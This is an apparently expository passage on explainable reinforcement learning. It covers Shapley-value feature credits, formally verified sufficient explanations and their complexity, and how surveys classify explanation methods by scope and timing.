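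In a version with a single goal, above square 4, the repaired method gives nonzero credit. The agent goes east from the left-hand column and north from the right-hand column. It starts in square 1 or 2 with equal probability, so it visits squares 1, 2 and 4 in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 and never enters square 3. If it moves east in square 2, it bumps into the edge, stays where it is and loses a point. If it instead goes north from square 2 with probability p at each attempt, and east otherwise, it bumps into the edge (1 − p)/p times on average before leaving the square.

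| Features known in square 2 | Probability of north | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4/5 | 7.75 |
| y = 1 | 2/3 | 7.5 |
| x = 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 |

The credit for x is ½ [(8 − 7.75) + (8 − 7.5)] = 0.375, and the credit for y is ½ [(7.5 − 7.75) + (8 − 8)] = −0.125. This time the negative number does reflect worse performance, because an agent that knows only that it is in the bottom row becomes more likely to make the eastward move that suits square 1. Beechey and colleagues found the same pattern in their own grid, where knowing only the row made the agent perform worse in one square.

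They also define a global version, which hides the features in every state instead of one and averages the credits over the states the agent visits. In their grid it gave 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y, so both coordinates help overall, although y does harm in one place. They suggest that engineers of a self-driving car could use these averages to see which parts of its input matter most for driving.

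### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

In 2025, Beechey and colleagues turned these distinctions into a general framework for explaining three targets. Behaviour is the action the agent chooses, an outcome is a consequence such as the return, and a prediction is an estimate of that outcome. Each target has its own v(C), but all three use the same Shapley formula.

Their main example is a vehicle that follows the signs at two junctions. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. At the first junction both turns lead to the goal equally fast, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map and ends the episode. As in the four-square world, the vehicle loses a point for each move and earns 10 for reaching the goal. The two features are the sign's direction and its distance, and either one is enough to tell the junctions apart.

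| Junction | Target | Value with no features | Value with either or both | Credit for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First | Return | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second | Return | 4 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Second | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign's direction has three different credits, all of them correct. One is positive because the direction made the vehicle turn right, one is zero because it made no difference to the length of the journey, and one is negative because it indicated that the goal was still far away.

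The credits can also have opposite signs when a feature does help. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent has to find a code of two letters, each A or B. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue gets a large positive credit for the next guess and for the return, because it narrows the options. But it gets a large negative credit for the predicted return, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of zero would have left only one.

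### What the fairness conditions leave open

The four conditions determine the credits only after the analyst has decided how to treat an unknown feature. Suppose the vehicle's network uses the direction on each sign and ignores the distance. Averaging over visited states still gives the distance half the credit for each turn, because on this route the direction can be inferred from the distance. The analyst can instead replace the unknown feature with a value drawn independently of the others. The distance then gets no credit, but the analyst has to run the network on signs that don't exist on the route, such as one that points right and shows 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over states that can occur, but accept that users may choose differently.

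Averaging many local explanations doesn't necessarily produce a global one. In the original four-square world, y's credit for the predicted return is −0.5 in both bottom squares and +0.5 in both top squares, so its average is zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's credits for behaviour and predictions always average to zero over the states the agent visits. This is because a forecast based on any fixed set of features is right on average, so adding a feature can't change the average forecast. Credits for outcomes don't have to average to zero, though the 2025 paper leaves open how a user could interpret their average.

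The amount of computation is another obstacle. An exact explanation has to consider every state for every subset of the features. For a Minesweeper board with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, that makes 2¹⁶ × 175,000, or roughly 11 billion, combinations. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained neural networks to estimate the credits. In a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answer, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. In a version with 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, training stabilized after about as many updates as in smaller versions.

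In the larger game, however, nobody can check the accuracy of the credits because the exact values can't feasibly be computed. One network estimates what the agent would do with features missing, and a second learns to divide those estimates among the features. A low training error for the second network shows that its outputs are consistent with the first network's estimates, which may be wrong. Beechey and Şimşek also note that user studies are still needed to establish whether such explanations help people understand agents better.

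Even experts can misinterpret correct credits. The 2023 paper reported that in a taxi simulation, the vertical coordinate contributed more to performance than the horizontal one, and gave the plausible explanation that knowing it stops the taxi from trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. The 2025 paper corrects this, because the two coordinates had accidentally been swapped. Beechey and colleagues blame the faulty explanation on looking at only some of the feature combinations in the sum.

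Researchers also use Shapley values to build readable policies. *ReShap* (2026) computes them for a trained policy's output and uses them to build a surrogate, which can be a decision tree or a linear or logistic regression. Crediting features for their effect on behaviour makes sense here, since a surrogate is meant to copy what the agent does. This credit doesn't show which features the agent needs to do well.

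### Features that guarantee a decision

Shapley values measure average influence, so a feature can have a high credit without settling the decision. Another line of research looks for guarantees. A set of features is sufficient for a decision if fixing those features at their current values forces the same decision, whatever values the other features take. In symbols, a set E is sufficient for the network N in state s if

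N(x) = N(s) for every x that agrees with s on all features in E

The set of all features is always sufficient, so the useful sets are small ones. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and two possible actions. For the input (1, 1, 1), the network outputs 15 and −4, so it picks action 1.

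If the third input stays at 1, the network picks action 1 whatever the other two are, so {3} is sufficient. The set {1, 2} is also sufficient, but neither 1 nor 2 is sufficient alone. Both {3} and {1, 2} are minimal, meaning that removing any member makes the set insufficient. Only {3} is a minimum, meaning that no sufficient set is smaller.

The opposite of a sufficient set is a contrastive set, a group of features whose alteration can change the decision. In the toy network, the smallest contrastive sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. A sufficient set must share at least one feature with every contrastive set, since otherwise the decision could change while every feature in the sufficient set stayed fixed. The smallest set that overlaps with both {1, 3} and {2, 3} is {3}. An analyst can therefore find the smallest sufficient set by collecting contrastive sets, which are often easy to find because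 neural networks tend to be sensitive to small changes.

### From one decision to several

An explanation of a run of k decisions is a list of feature sets E₁ to E_k, one per step. It is sufficient if the network takes the same k actions in every possible run that has the same values for those features at each step. A run is possible if each state can follow from the previous one, given the action the network chose.

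Suppose the toy network's third input never changes between steps. The agent starts in (1, 1, 1), moves to (1, 0, 1), and picks action 1 both times. Fixing the third input at step 1 forces the first action. It also fixes the third input at step 2, which forces the second action. The explanation therefore needs one feature at step 1 and none at step 2.

A simpler approach is to explain each step separately and combine the results, which gives {3} at step 1 and {3} at step 2. The combined explanation is sound because each set guarantees the action at its own step, regardless of what happened at the other steps. But it ignores how one state leads to the next, so it lists the third input twice. Such an explanation can contain unnecessary features even when each step's explanation is as small as possible.

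The same thing happens in the four-square world with one goal. From square 1, the agent goes east and then north. The joined explanation would include the column twice, but the starting column alone guarantees both moves, because going east from the left-hand column always puts the agent in the right-hand one.

### Searching for the smallest explanation

Bassan and colleagues compared four ways of finding such explanations. All four use a verifier, a program that either finds an input that makes the network break a stated condition or proves that no such input exists. Verifying a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

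The plain search links k copies of the network into one large network and treats the whole run as a single decision. The joined search explains every step separately. The incremental search goes through the run from the start and needs only one copy of the network for each candidate. The reversed search collects contrastive sets for each step and works backwards to check whether earlier states could lead to the changes those sets require. It then finds the smallest explanation that overlaps with every set.

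The main test used agents that move around a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent sees eight features: its own two coordinates, the target's two coordinates and four obstacle sensors. The researchers recorded 100 runs of 6 to 14 steps and cut them into 931 shorter and longer pieces. The time limit was three hours per step. These are the results when the aim was the smallest possible explanation:

| Search | Average size | Average time (seconds) | Cases solved |
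|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14 | 405 | 29.8% |
| Joined single steps | 35 | 4 | 98.3% |
| Incremental | 7 | 1,396 | 17.9% |
| Reversed | 7 | 39 | 99.7% |

Joined explanations were thus five times as large as those from the reversed search. The reversed search also solved far more cases than the plain search. The averages cover only solved cases, so the sizes for the plain and incremental searches come from far fewer runs. In one example, five of the 64 feature values were enough to guarantee all eight moves. These five values gave part of the agent's location at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step.

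In the original table, Bassan and colleagues use "local" for a minimal explanation, which stops being an explanation if any feature is removed, and "global" for a minimum one, the smallest of all. Neither word refers to scope, and every row of the table is about explaining particular runs. A minimal explanation is much easier to find than a minimum one. The incremental search solved 99.7 per cent of cases and took about one second on average, but the average size of its explanations was 18.

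A second test, with a simulated wheeled robot, gave similar results. Joined explanations averaged 17 features, and those from the reversed search averaged 5. The reversed search solved 96.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.1 per cent for the plain search.

Bassan and colleagues also used LIME and SHAP to select as many features as the smallest proven explanation contained, and checked whether those features were sufficient. For single decisions in the grid, LIME succeeded in 15 per cent of cases and SHAP in 2 per cent. For runs of four or more steps, neither succeeded in the grid, and each succeeded in at most about 2 per cent of cases with the robot. The test is demanding because it allows no spare features and requires a guarantee that neither method was designed to give. Still, the results show that users shouldn't assume the most influential features are enough to determine the decision.

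A proven explanation describes the network rather than a simplified copy, so it avoids the compounding errors of surrogate policies, but the method only works on small systems. The networks in the grid test had two layers of eight neurons, which implies about 180 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly 680,000 in the Atari network. In the worst case, the search time still grows exponentially with the number of steps. The analyst must also write exact rules for how one state can follow another. For the robot, Bassan and colleagues simplified these rules by considering only runs in which every move, except perhaps the last, was a turn.

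*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) extends the approach. It explains a single action by finding the connected region of states in which the agent would take the same action, along with the smallest changes to the state that would alter its choice. In the four-square world with one goal, the region around square 2 consists of squares 2 and 4, and the smallest change is to move the agent to the other column. The search is exact and needs no access to the network's inner workings, but it requires states made up of separate, discrete features. When applied to agents at different stages of training, it showed that their choices were erratic early on and stable later.

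*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) defines sufficient and contrastive explanations for requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "the robot eventually reaches the target". Users can therefore ask about a property of a run as well as its exact list of actions. The paper demonstrates the idea with a prototype.

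### Is one decision easier to explain than a whole model?

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) tested the intuition that explaining one decision is easier than explaining a whole model. They considered classifiers with binary features and two possible outputs. A set of features is locally sufficient if it guarantees the output for one given input, and globally sufficient if it does so for every input, so that the remaining features never affect the output. The task is to find the smallest set of each kind.

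| Model | Smallest local set | Smallest global set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows moderately with the size of the problem. No known method solves NP-complete or coNP-complete problems without exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still. The intuition therefore holds for linear classifiers but fails for the other two.

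A linear classifier adds up the weights of the features that are switched on and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the weights are 15, 10, 6 and 1, and the threshold is 20. If all four features are on, a smallest local set can be found by taking the largest weights until they reach the threshold, which here gives 15 and 10. It is harder to answer the global question of whether a feature ever affects the output. The feature with weight 1 does so only if some combination of the other weights adds up to exactly 19, and none does. With a threshold of 22 it would matter, because 15 + 6 = 21. When there are many features, answering this question means deciding whether some of the weights add up to a given total, which is a well-known hard problem called subset sum.

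Decision trees and neural networks are easier to handle globally because each has only one minimal globally sufficient set of features. Suppose that S and T are both globally sufficient, and we change features outside their overlap. We first change those outside S, which leaves the output the same because S is sufficient. The remaining ones lie outside T, so changing them also leaves the output the same. The overlap is therefore sufficient too. Two different minimal sets can't exist, because their overlap would be a smaller sufficient set.

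This argument fails for a single input, since the guarantee covers only the values in that input. The toy network has two minimal local sets for (1, 1, 1), {3} and {1, 2}, which do not overlap. In bad cases the number of minimal local sets grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ. A program that discards unnecessary features one by one may discard feature 3 first and end up with {1, 2}, missing the smaller set. The same program always finds the smallest global set, in any order. Checking whether a feature can be discarded is quick for a decision tree, while a neural network requires a call to a verifier, but only one call per feature.

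Whether global explanations are easier to compute than local ones depends on the question. Bassan and colleagues found that checking whether a feature is indispensable to a neural network's output is easy for one input but coNP-complete for all inputs. Counting how many ways of filling in the other features preserve the output is equally hard locally and globally for all three kinds of model.

An explanation that is easy to find can still be uninformative. In the toy network, each of the three inputs affects the action in some situation, so the only globally sufficient set is {1, 2, 3}. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) acknowledges that strict globally sufficient sets often include nearly all the features.

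### From classifiers to policies

A deterministic policy with two-valued features and two actions is mathematically one of these classifiers, so the theorems apply to it directly. The hardness results still hold with more actions, because two actions are a special case. The argument that there is only one minimal global set also holds, because it does not depend on the number of outputs.

The result that made global explanations easier to find assumes that every combination of feature values is possible, but an agent usually meets only some of them. The vehicle that follows road signs sees two states, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles". In these states, either the direction or the distance alone determines the turn, so there are now two minimal global sets with no overlap. The proof fails here because it relies on an intermediate state such as "right, 2 miles", which never occurs. An analyst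 who wants to explain only the states an agent can reach therefore can't rely on this result. Finding out which states are reachable may also be a hard problem.

The theorems also cover only part of what people want to know about an agent. They deal with one output at a time, so they don't establish how hard it is to explain an episode. They also don't cover policies that choose at random, which have no single output to guarantee. A sufficient set for an action doesn't explain the return, and a global set lists the features that matter but not how the agent uses them. In the four-square world with one goal, the global set is {x}, which doesn't show that the agent goes east on the left and north on the right.

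Bassan, Huang and Katz relax the guarantee in a way that suits policies better. They require a set of features to preserve the output with at least a chosen probability. The analyst can compute how likely the output is to be preserved from a finite collection of inputs, such as the states an agent visited. They prove that, for a fixed collection, a minimal global set can be found in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. Finding a minimal local set remains NP-hard.

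The difference comes from how adding a feature to the set changes the probability. For the agent with one goal, a randomly chosen visited state has the same action as square 2 with probability 4/5. Restricting the choice to states in the same row lowers the probability to 2/3, so adding a feature weakens the local guarantee. But the average over all visited states rises from 0.68 to 0.73. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that adding a feature never lowers this global average. A program that removes features one at a time can therefore stop as soon as no single removal is acceptable, because removing several at once wouldn't be acceptable either.

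Recorded states also cause a problem when the features are precise measurements. If no two recorded states have the same distance reading, the distance alone identifies each state, so it counts as sufficient for every action even if the network ignores it.

*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) studies a kind of global explanation that is more informative about what a model does. A necessary reason is a condition that holds for every input in a given class. For the agent with one goal, an example is "whenever it goes east, it is in the left-hand column". The paper determines how hard it is to find minimal conditions of this kind for several families of classifiers, and leaves practical algorithms to future work.

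## How surveys sort the methods by scope and timing

Researchers sorted explanation methods for classifiers by scope and timing before doing the same for agents. Puiutta and Veith brought both distinctions into reinforcement learning in 2020. Saulières, who drew on twelve surveys of the field, notes that Puiutta and Veith used "the taxonomy of classifiers". The categories therefore suit models that turn one input into one output, and some methods for agents fit them badly.

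### Where the two distinctions came from

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, made an early version of the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods. He distinguished transparency, which means people can follow how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which give useful information about a model but often don't reveal how it works. He called this division useful but "not absolute".

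Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning and thought a broader scope would make the discussion less clear, but two of his examples of post-hoc explanation involved reinforcement learning. One was a heat map of a deep network that estimates action values. The other paired an agent with a second model that produced sentences about the agent's strategy. The second model had learned from human players' explanations, so its sentences could sound plausible without describing what drove the agent's decisions.

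Lipton treated local explanations as one of four types of post-hoc explanation, alongside text, visualisations and comparisons with similar examples, rather than making scope a separate distinction. He noted, however, that following one decision through a decision tree can take far less work than reading the whole tree. A balanced tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions before each decision has 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million, which is too many to take in, though anyone can trace one path through it. Lipton denied that decision trees, rule lists and linear models are intrinsically interpretable, because a large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

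Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) surveyed explanation methods across AI. It sorted them by three criteria, which *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) summarises: whether people can understand the model itself or need a post-hoc method, whether the explanation is global or local, and whether the method works for any model or only for one type.

Puiutta and Veith took much of their wording from *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* by Du, Liu and Hu (2018), which has examples of all four combinations of scope and timing. A small decision tree is intrinsic and global. An attention mechanism is intrinsic and local. This part of a network weights each piece of the input, so a user of a translation program can see which source words counted most for each translated word. Working out what the neurons in the middle layers respond to is post-hoc and global,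 and measuring how much each input feature contributed to one prediction is post-hoc and local.

Du and colleagues define a post-hoc method as one that creates a second model to explain the first, but their examples don't always match this definition. Many heat maps need no second model, because the analyst just calculates how sensitive the network's output is to each part of the input. A decision tree fitted to a trained network is a second model, yet Du and colleagues class it as intrinsic. Puiutta and Veith class the same kind of tree as post-hoc.

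Either label can be right, depending on how people use the tree. The tree is a post-hoc explanation while the network still controls the agent, but it becomes the agent's policy if the analyst replaces the network with it.

### The first survey of explainable reinforcement learning

Puiutta and Veith knew of no earlier overview of the field. They searched Google Scholar for "explainable reinforcement learning" and for variants with words such as "transparent" and "understandable". They checked the results for relevance, followed up citations and reference lists, and kept only papers from 2010 to 2020. They say that their list is not exhaustive and that they classified the papers according to their own understanding.

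| Category | Methods |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic, global | Programmatic policies (programs in a readable language); fuzzy policies (if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true) |
| Intrinsic, local | Hierarchical policies (plans made of named subtasks) |
| Post-hoc, global | Genetic programming (equations found by simulated evolution); reward decomposition (a separate value for each part of the reward); deep Q-network analysis (a study of what a value network has learned); autonomous policy explanation (descriptions of a robot controller's policy); policy distillation (a new network that copies trained ones) |
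| Post-hoc, local | Interestingness elements (notable parts of an agent's experience); autonomous self-explanation (an agent's descriptions of its own behaviour); structural causal models (diagrams of how actions lead to outcomes); complementary reinforcement learning (a graph that simplifies the policy) |
| Post-hoc, listed under both scopes | Expected consequences (a comparison of what different choices lead to); soft decision trees and linear model U-trees (two kinds of tree fitted to a network) |

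The last three methods appear in both post-hoc cells of the original two-by-two table, so the post-hoc global cell has eight entries and the post-hoc local cell has seven. The intrinsic cells add two global methods and one local one. The table therefore has 18 entries for 15 methods, although Puiutta and Veith refer to 13 in their discussion. Twelve of the 15 are post-hoc. The split by scope is more even, with ten global entries and eight local ones.

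Several placements are debatable. Policy distillation produces another neural network, which may be as hard to read as the ones it copies. Reward decomposition requires the designer to split the reward before training, which doesn't fit the definition of a post-hoc method. Puiutta and Veith list complementary reinforcement learning and interestingness elements as local, but Saulières groups the work of the same researchers with methods that describe a whole policy. In a table of 15 methods, a few such decisions can noticeably change the proportions.

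### Plans made of two-word instructions

The only intrinsic local method comes from *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* by Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017). They trained an agent in the block-building game Minecraft to make plans out of two-word instructions, such as "Get blue". The agent learns to find a block, get one, put one down, and stack two of the same colour. The blocks come in six colours, so these four skills make 24 tasks.

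The agent learns one skill at a time, in an order chosen by people. It starts with a single network that can only find blocks. At each later stage it gets a new policy with four parts:

1. The base policy is the complete policy from the previous stage.
2. The instruction policy chooses a skill and a colour, and passes these two words to the base policy.
3. The flat policy chooses a basic action, such as "turn left", without using the base policy.
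4. The switch policy decides at each step whether to send an instruction or take a basic action.

For the task "Stack blue", the top level goes through three steps: "Get blue", "Find blue" and "Put blue". To carry out "Get blue", the next level down first sends "Find blue" to the level below it. "Put blue" takes only one basic action, "put down". After sending an instruction, the higher level waits until the lower one has finished its attempt.

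Shu and colleagues also recorded which instructions followed which in successful episodes and made the agent more likely to repeat those sequences. The record shows, for example, that the agent must get a block before it can put it down.

Each stage of training has two phases. In the first, the agent practises only old tasks to learn which instructions produce which behaviour. The second phase adds new tasks and begins once the agent's average reward passes 0.9. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a task and a penalty of 0.5 for an instruction that can't be carried out, such as finding a block that isn't there.

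The higher level can use the old skills only through these words, so a log of the instructions records the plan the agent followed. This makes the explanation intrinsic. It is also local because it covers the choices made in one situation. One published plan for a "Get" task has no "Find" step because the agent was already in front of the block. In another, "Find" appears twice in a row because the first attempt failed.

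The log doesn't show why the agent chose a particular instruction. A neural network makes that choice based on an 84 × 84 pixel image, and the two words don't show which parts of the image mattered. Basic actions such as "turn left" have no further explanation either.

The lower level may also fail to complete the task it is given. The agent succeeded in 99.5 per cent of "Find" tasks in the rooms used for training, but in 72.3 per cent after the wall between the two rooms was removed. In that larger room, "Find blue" in the log is weaker evidence that the agent reached a blue block. Shu and colleagues supported their claim of interpretability with sample plans, but did not test whether the plans helped people understand the agent.

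In performance tests, the hierarchy helped. In the larger room, it succeeded in 64.8 per cent of "Get" tasks, compared with 45.0 per cent for a single flat network. In another test, agents trained with only one block in the room had to pick the right block out of several. The hierarchical agent succeeded 94 per cent of the time and the flat one 29 per cent. The flat network also failed to learn the full set of 24 tasks adequately in four days of training.

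These results are a counterexample to a trade-off that Du and colleagues describe and Puiutta and Veith repeat, in which intrinsic methods explain accurately but tend to perform worse. Shu and colleagues probably avoided the trade-off because they kept the networks instead of replacing them with something simpler. They only required one level to communicate with the next in words, so people can read the plan but not the networks that produce it.

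### Methods tied to one type of model

Adadi and Berrada's third criterion, which Puiutta and Veith's table omits, is whether a method works for only one type of model (model-specific) or for any type (model-agnostic). Puiutta and Veith note that this distinction usually coincides with timing, since intrinsic methods are model-specific and post-hoc methods are usually model-agnostic.

A readable policy is an explanation only of itself, and knowing how to read a decision tree doesn't help an analyst understand a neural network. An analyst can fit a surrogate to any policy, however, because fitting one requires only a record of the policy's actions.

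Intrinsic methods are usually model-specific. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review that found more than 200 articles proposing new methods, also describes almost all of them this way. Post-hoc methods are more mixed. For example, an analyst can produce a heat map by hiding patches of the input one at a time, which works for any model because it needs no access to the model's inner workings. An analyst can also produce one by calculating gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each pixel changes, but this method is not model-agnostic because it usually requires working backwards through the network's layers.

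*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) classifies 14 common methods for supervised models by the same three criteria:

| Timing | Model-specific | Model-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 6 | 0 |
| Post-hoc | 5 | 3 |

So most of the post-hoc methods in this list are model-specific. Classifying the six intrinsic entries as intrinsic is also open to dispute, because they include random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. Du and colleagues call such combinations "typically inscrutable to humans" and discuss them under post-hoc explanation.

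The link between timing and model type also varies by field. In computational pathology, where models analyze tissue images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats the three criteria as independent and finds that most methods are post-hoc, model-specific and local.

Some explanation methods for reinforcement learning also work with only one type of network. The deep Q-network analysis in Puiutta and Veith's table applies only to deep Q-networks. Saulières describes two methods that turn a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs, into a finite-state machine, a chart with a limited number of states, each labelled with an action. The chart is a surrogate for the policy, but these methods can produce it only if the policy is a recurrent network.

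Researchers still use the two distinctions. *TREX*, from March 2026, describes them as "commonly used", cites Adadi and Berrada as well as Puiutta and Veith, and presents its own method as post-hoc. The method records an agent's behaviour, cuts it into segments of 20 steps and groups similar segments. It then trains one copy of the agent on all the segments, and further copies with one group left out each time.

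In one test, the agent steered a simulated robot that had to balance speed against energy use. One group of segments consisted of small, slow hops. Leaving this group out raised the copy's speed score from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered its energy-saving score from 2,129 to 1,813, which suggests that the agent used these hops to save energy. The method is clearly post-hoc, but whether it is model-specific depends on what supplies the descriptions used to group the segments. In this test, the agent's own network did, but a separate program could have.

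### Why post-hoc methods outnumber intrinsic ones

Puiutta and Veith infer from their table that post-hoc methods are more common because it is apparently easier to simplify a complex model than to build a simple one. They argue that reinforcement learning models are very complex because they take on tasks that are too hard for other kinds of learning.

Many of the twelve post-hoc methods explain a policy without simplifying it. Reward decomposition, for example, splits a value into parts, and a structural causal model describes how actions affect the environment. The number of post-hoc methods is therefore weak evidence of how easy it is to make a simpler policy.

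The intrinsic side of the table has a similar problem. To build a programmatic policy, designers first train a neural network and then search for a program that behaves as much like the network as possible. Puiutta and Veith describe this procedure but list the result as intrinsic, while Saulières lists it as a surrogate. He also moves genetic programming from post-hoc to inherently understandable. The two changes cancel out in the totals, but they show how much the totals depend on who sorts the papers.

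Saulières's review is much larger, covering more than 250 papers, of which he lists 88 under interpretable policies. He collected papers from the twelve surveys, the works they led him to, and his own Google Scholar search, with a cutoff of 2024. He separates surrogates from policies he calls inherently understandable, which the agent learns directly in a readable form.

| Form of the policy | Inherently understandable | Surrogate |
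|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 20 | 0 |
| Rules | 12 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
| Graph | 5 | 9 |
| Equation | 4 | 2 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |
| Total stated | 54 | 34 |

The surrogate column adds up to 35, one more than the stated total, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Puiutta and Veith concluded that most methods imitate and simplify a complex model instead of designing a simple one. In Saulières's list, methods that produce a readable policy more often learn it directly than by imitation.

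That lead depends on what counts as readable. Only 12 of the 20 works on hierarchies focus on interpretability, because researchers developed hierarchical learning mainly to improve performance. Saulières also says that four of the works on decision trees had other aims. Without those four and the other eight works on hierarchies, the first total falls to 42, which is still more than 34. But a hierarchy can consist of neural networks, as the Minecraft agent does, so it may not be readable. Leaving out all 20 works on hierarchies and the four on trees lowers the total to 30, slightly below the 34 for surrogates.

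How researchers obtain a policy also depends on its form. They have mostly learned rules directly, but have more often obtained decision trees by imitation. One likely reason is that good methods already existed for fitting trees to labelled data, which a trained network can supply.

The 54 and 34 works also don't cover all intrinsic and post-hoc methods. Saulières has a separate category for policy summaries, such as a short selection of episodes that shows an agent's strengths and weaknesses. Nearly all of its 29 entries describe a policy without making it readable. Adding them to the 34 surrogates gives 63, more than the 54 intrinsic works, even before counting the methods that explain single actions. Puiutta and Veith may therefore be right that post-hoc methods are more common, though Saulières's figures don't support the reason they give.

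### Paper counts as evidence of difficulty

A count of papers shows which approaches researchers have tried and published, and it can reveal gaps, such as Puiutta and Veith's intrinsic local cell, which has only one entry. It is much weaker evidence of how hard a problem is, because a hard problem may attract many papers if nobody has solved it, or few if failed attempts go unpublished.

Convenience can also explain the numbers. A team whose agent already performs well can apply a post-hoc method to it immediately, whereas an intrinsic method would require training a new agent. The team might therefore choose a post-hoc method even if simple policies were easy to learn.

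Search terms also affect the counts. A keyword search for "explainable" would miss a small, readable controller whose designer describes it only as a control method. Saulières deliberately included some works with aims other than explanation, which is one reason his count of understandable policies is so high.

A direct test of Puiutta and Veith's inference would produce readable policies for the same task in two ways, by learning them from reward and by copying a trained network. With the same computing budget and limit on policy size, the difference in return would show which was easier. The racing experiment they describe for programmatic policies instead compares a readable program with an opaque neural network. The program drove more smoothly and coped better with unfamiliar tracks, but its lap times were slower. These results don't show whether learning the program directly from reward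 would have been harder.

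## Where surveys find the two distinctions insufficient

Puiutta and Veith followed earlier classifications that they call "rough", meaning that the categories are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Some reinforcement learning methods fit two categories and others fit none. Later surveys have proposed several replacements and extensions, but Saulières finds no consensus on which to use.

### Methods that fit two boxes, or none

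A decision tree copied from a trained network can be classed as post-hoc if it explains the network or intrinsic if it replaces it, and surveys label such trees differently. Saulières classifies VIPER, a method that trains decision trees on a finished network's choices, as a surrogate model. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) list it among "self-explainable" agents, which they also call intrinsic. Milani and colleagues describe such trees as intrinsically interpretable policies that come from a post-hoc conversion.

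The label affects what a user should check. If a tree disagrees with the network in one square of the four-square world, it is a slightly wrong explanation of the network but an exact explanation of any agent it controls. The user should check the tree's fidelity if it is meant to explain the network, and its performance if it controls the agent.

Reward decomposition, which gives each part of the reward its own value, is hard to classify under both distinctions. Puiutta and Veith classify it as global, while Saulières puts it under explanations of single actions. Both classifications are defensible, since the designer's list of reward parts is the same in every state but the user sees a comparison of two actions in one state. The explanation of one decision can also depend on the rest of the policy, because the values being compared are forecasts of everything the agent will do next. In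 the four-square world, the agent receives the bonus of 10 that favours going north from square 1 only on its second move, and only if the policy also goes north from square 3.

Reward decomposition is also hard to classify by timing. It doesn't fit the usual post-hoc label because it splits the reward before training, but it isn't intrinsic either, because the networks that estimate the separate values can be as opaque as any others.

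The scope distinction also has no category for an explanation of one episode, which covers more than one decision but less than the whole policy. For example, the 2021 method EDGE predicts an episode's final reward and marks the time steps that mattered most. For a lost game of Pong, it produces a strip of screens with a coloured bar under each, from yellow for unimportant moments to red for those that mattered most to the defeat. Krajna and colleagues classify EDGE as global. Qing and colleagues mention that it also learns from patterns across episodes, which partly supports that label. However, an explanation of one defeat may reveal little about how the agent wins.

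The two distinctions provide no category for explanations of how training produced the policy. Milani and colleagues describe a method that finds the training experiences whose removal would most change the agent's value estimates, which helps engineers judge whether they have enough data and what kind is missing. Such facts may not be recoverable from the finished policy. For example, if an agent in the four-square world prefers one of two equally good routes only because it tried that one first, neither a heat map nor a complete printout of the policy would show why.

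### Sorting by parts of the learning process

Milani and colleagues replaced both distinctions with three categories:

- Feature importance covers the immediate context of a single action.
- Learning process and MDP covers the training experiences, or the parts of the Markov decision process such as its reward, that led to the agent's behaviour.
- Policy level covers long-term behaviour, for instance through a summary of typical episodes.

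Adding a middle category between feature importance and policy-level explanations accounts for training and makes it possible to state the limits of each kind of explanation. Feature importance doesn't convey plans or subtasks. Policy-level summaries have to leave out detail. Explanations in the middle category usually need extra information or extra learning during training, so an analyst can't produce them for an agent that already exists.

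A drawback of this classification is that it puts readable policies under feature importance, alongside heat maps, although a small decision tree shows the whole policy. Qing and colleagues object to this overlap, and point out that a policy written as a program also explains how the agent pursues long-term goals. They add that some methods for summarising behaviour also pick out training data, so these methods belong in two categories. Milani and colleagues had already distinguished the two, saying that summaries use whole trajectories to show long-term behaviour, whereas the other methods identify individual transitions that influenced learning. They don't make a comparable distinction for readable programs.

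Qing and colleagues reject the older distinctions as unsuited to reinforcement learning because they were developed for models that predict from data, not agents that act to earn reward. They instead sort methods by whether they explain the agent model, the reward, the state or the task. The task category covers agents that divide a job into subtasks. Their most useful refinement is to split explanations of the state into past trajectories, the current observation and predictions of the future. A heat map then belongs under the current observation and EDGE under past trajectories.

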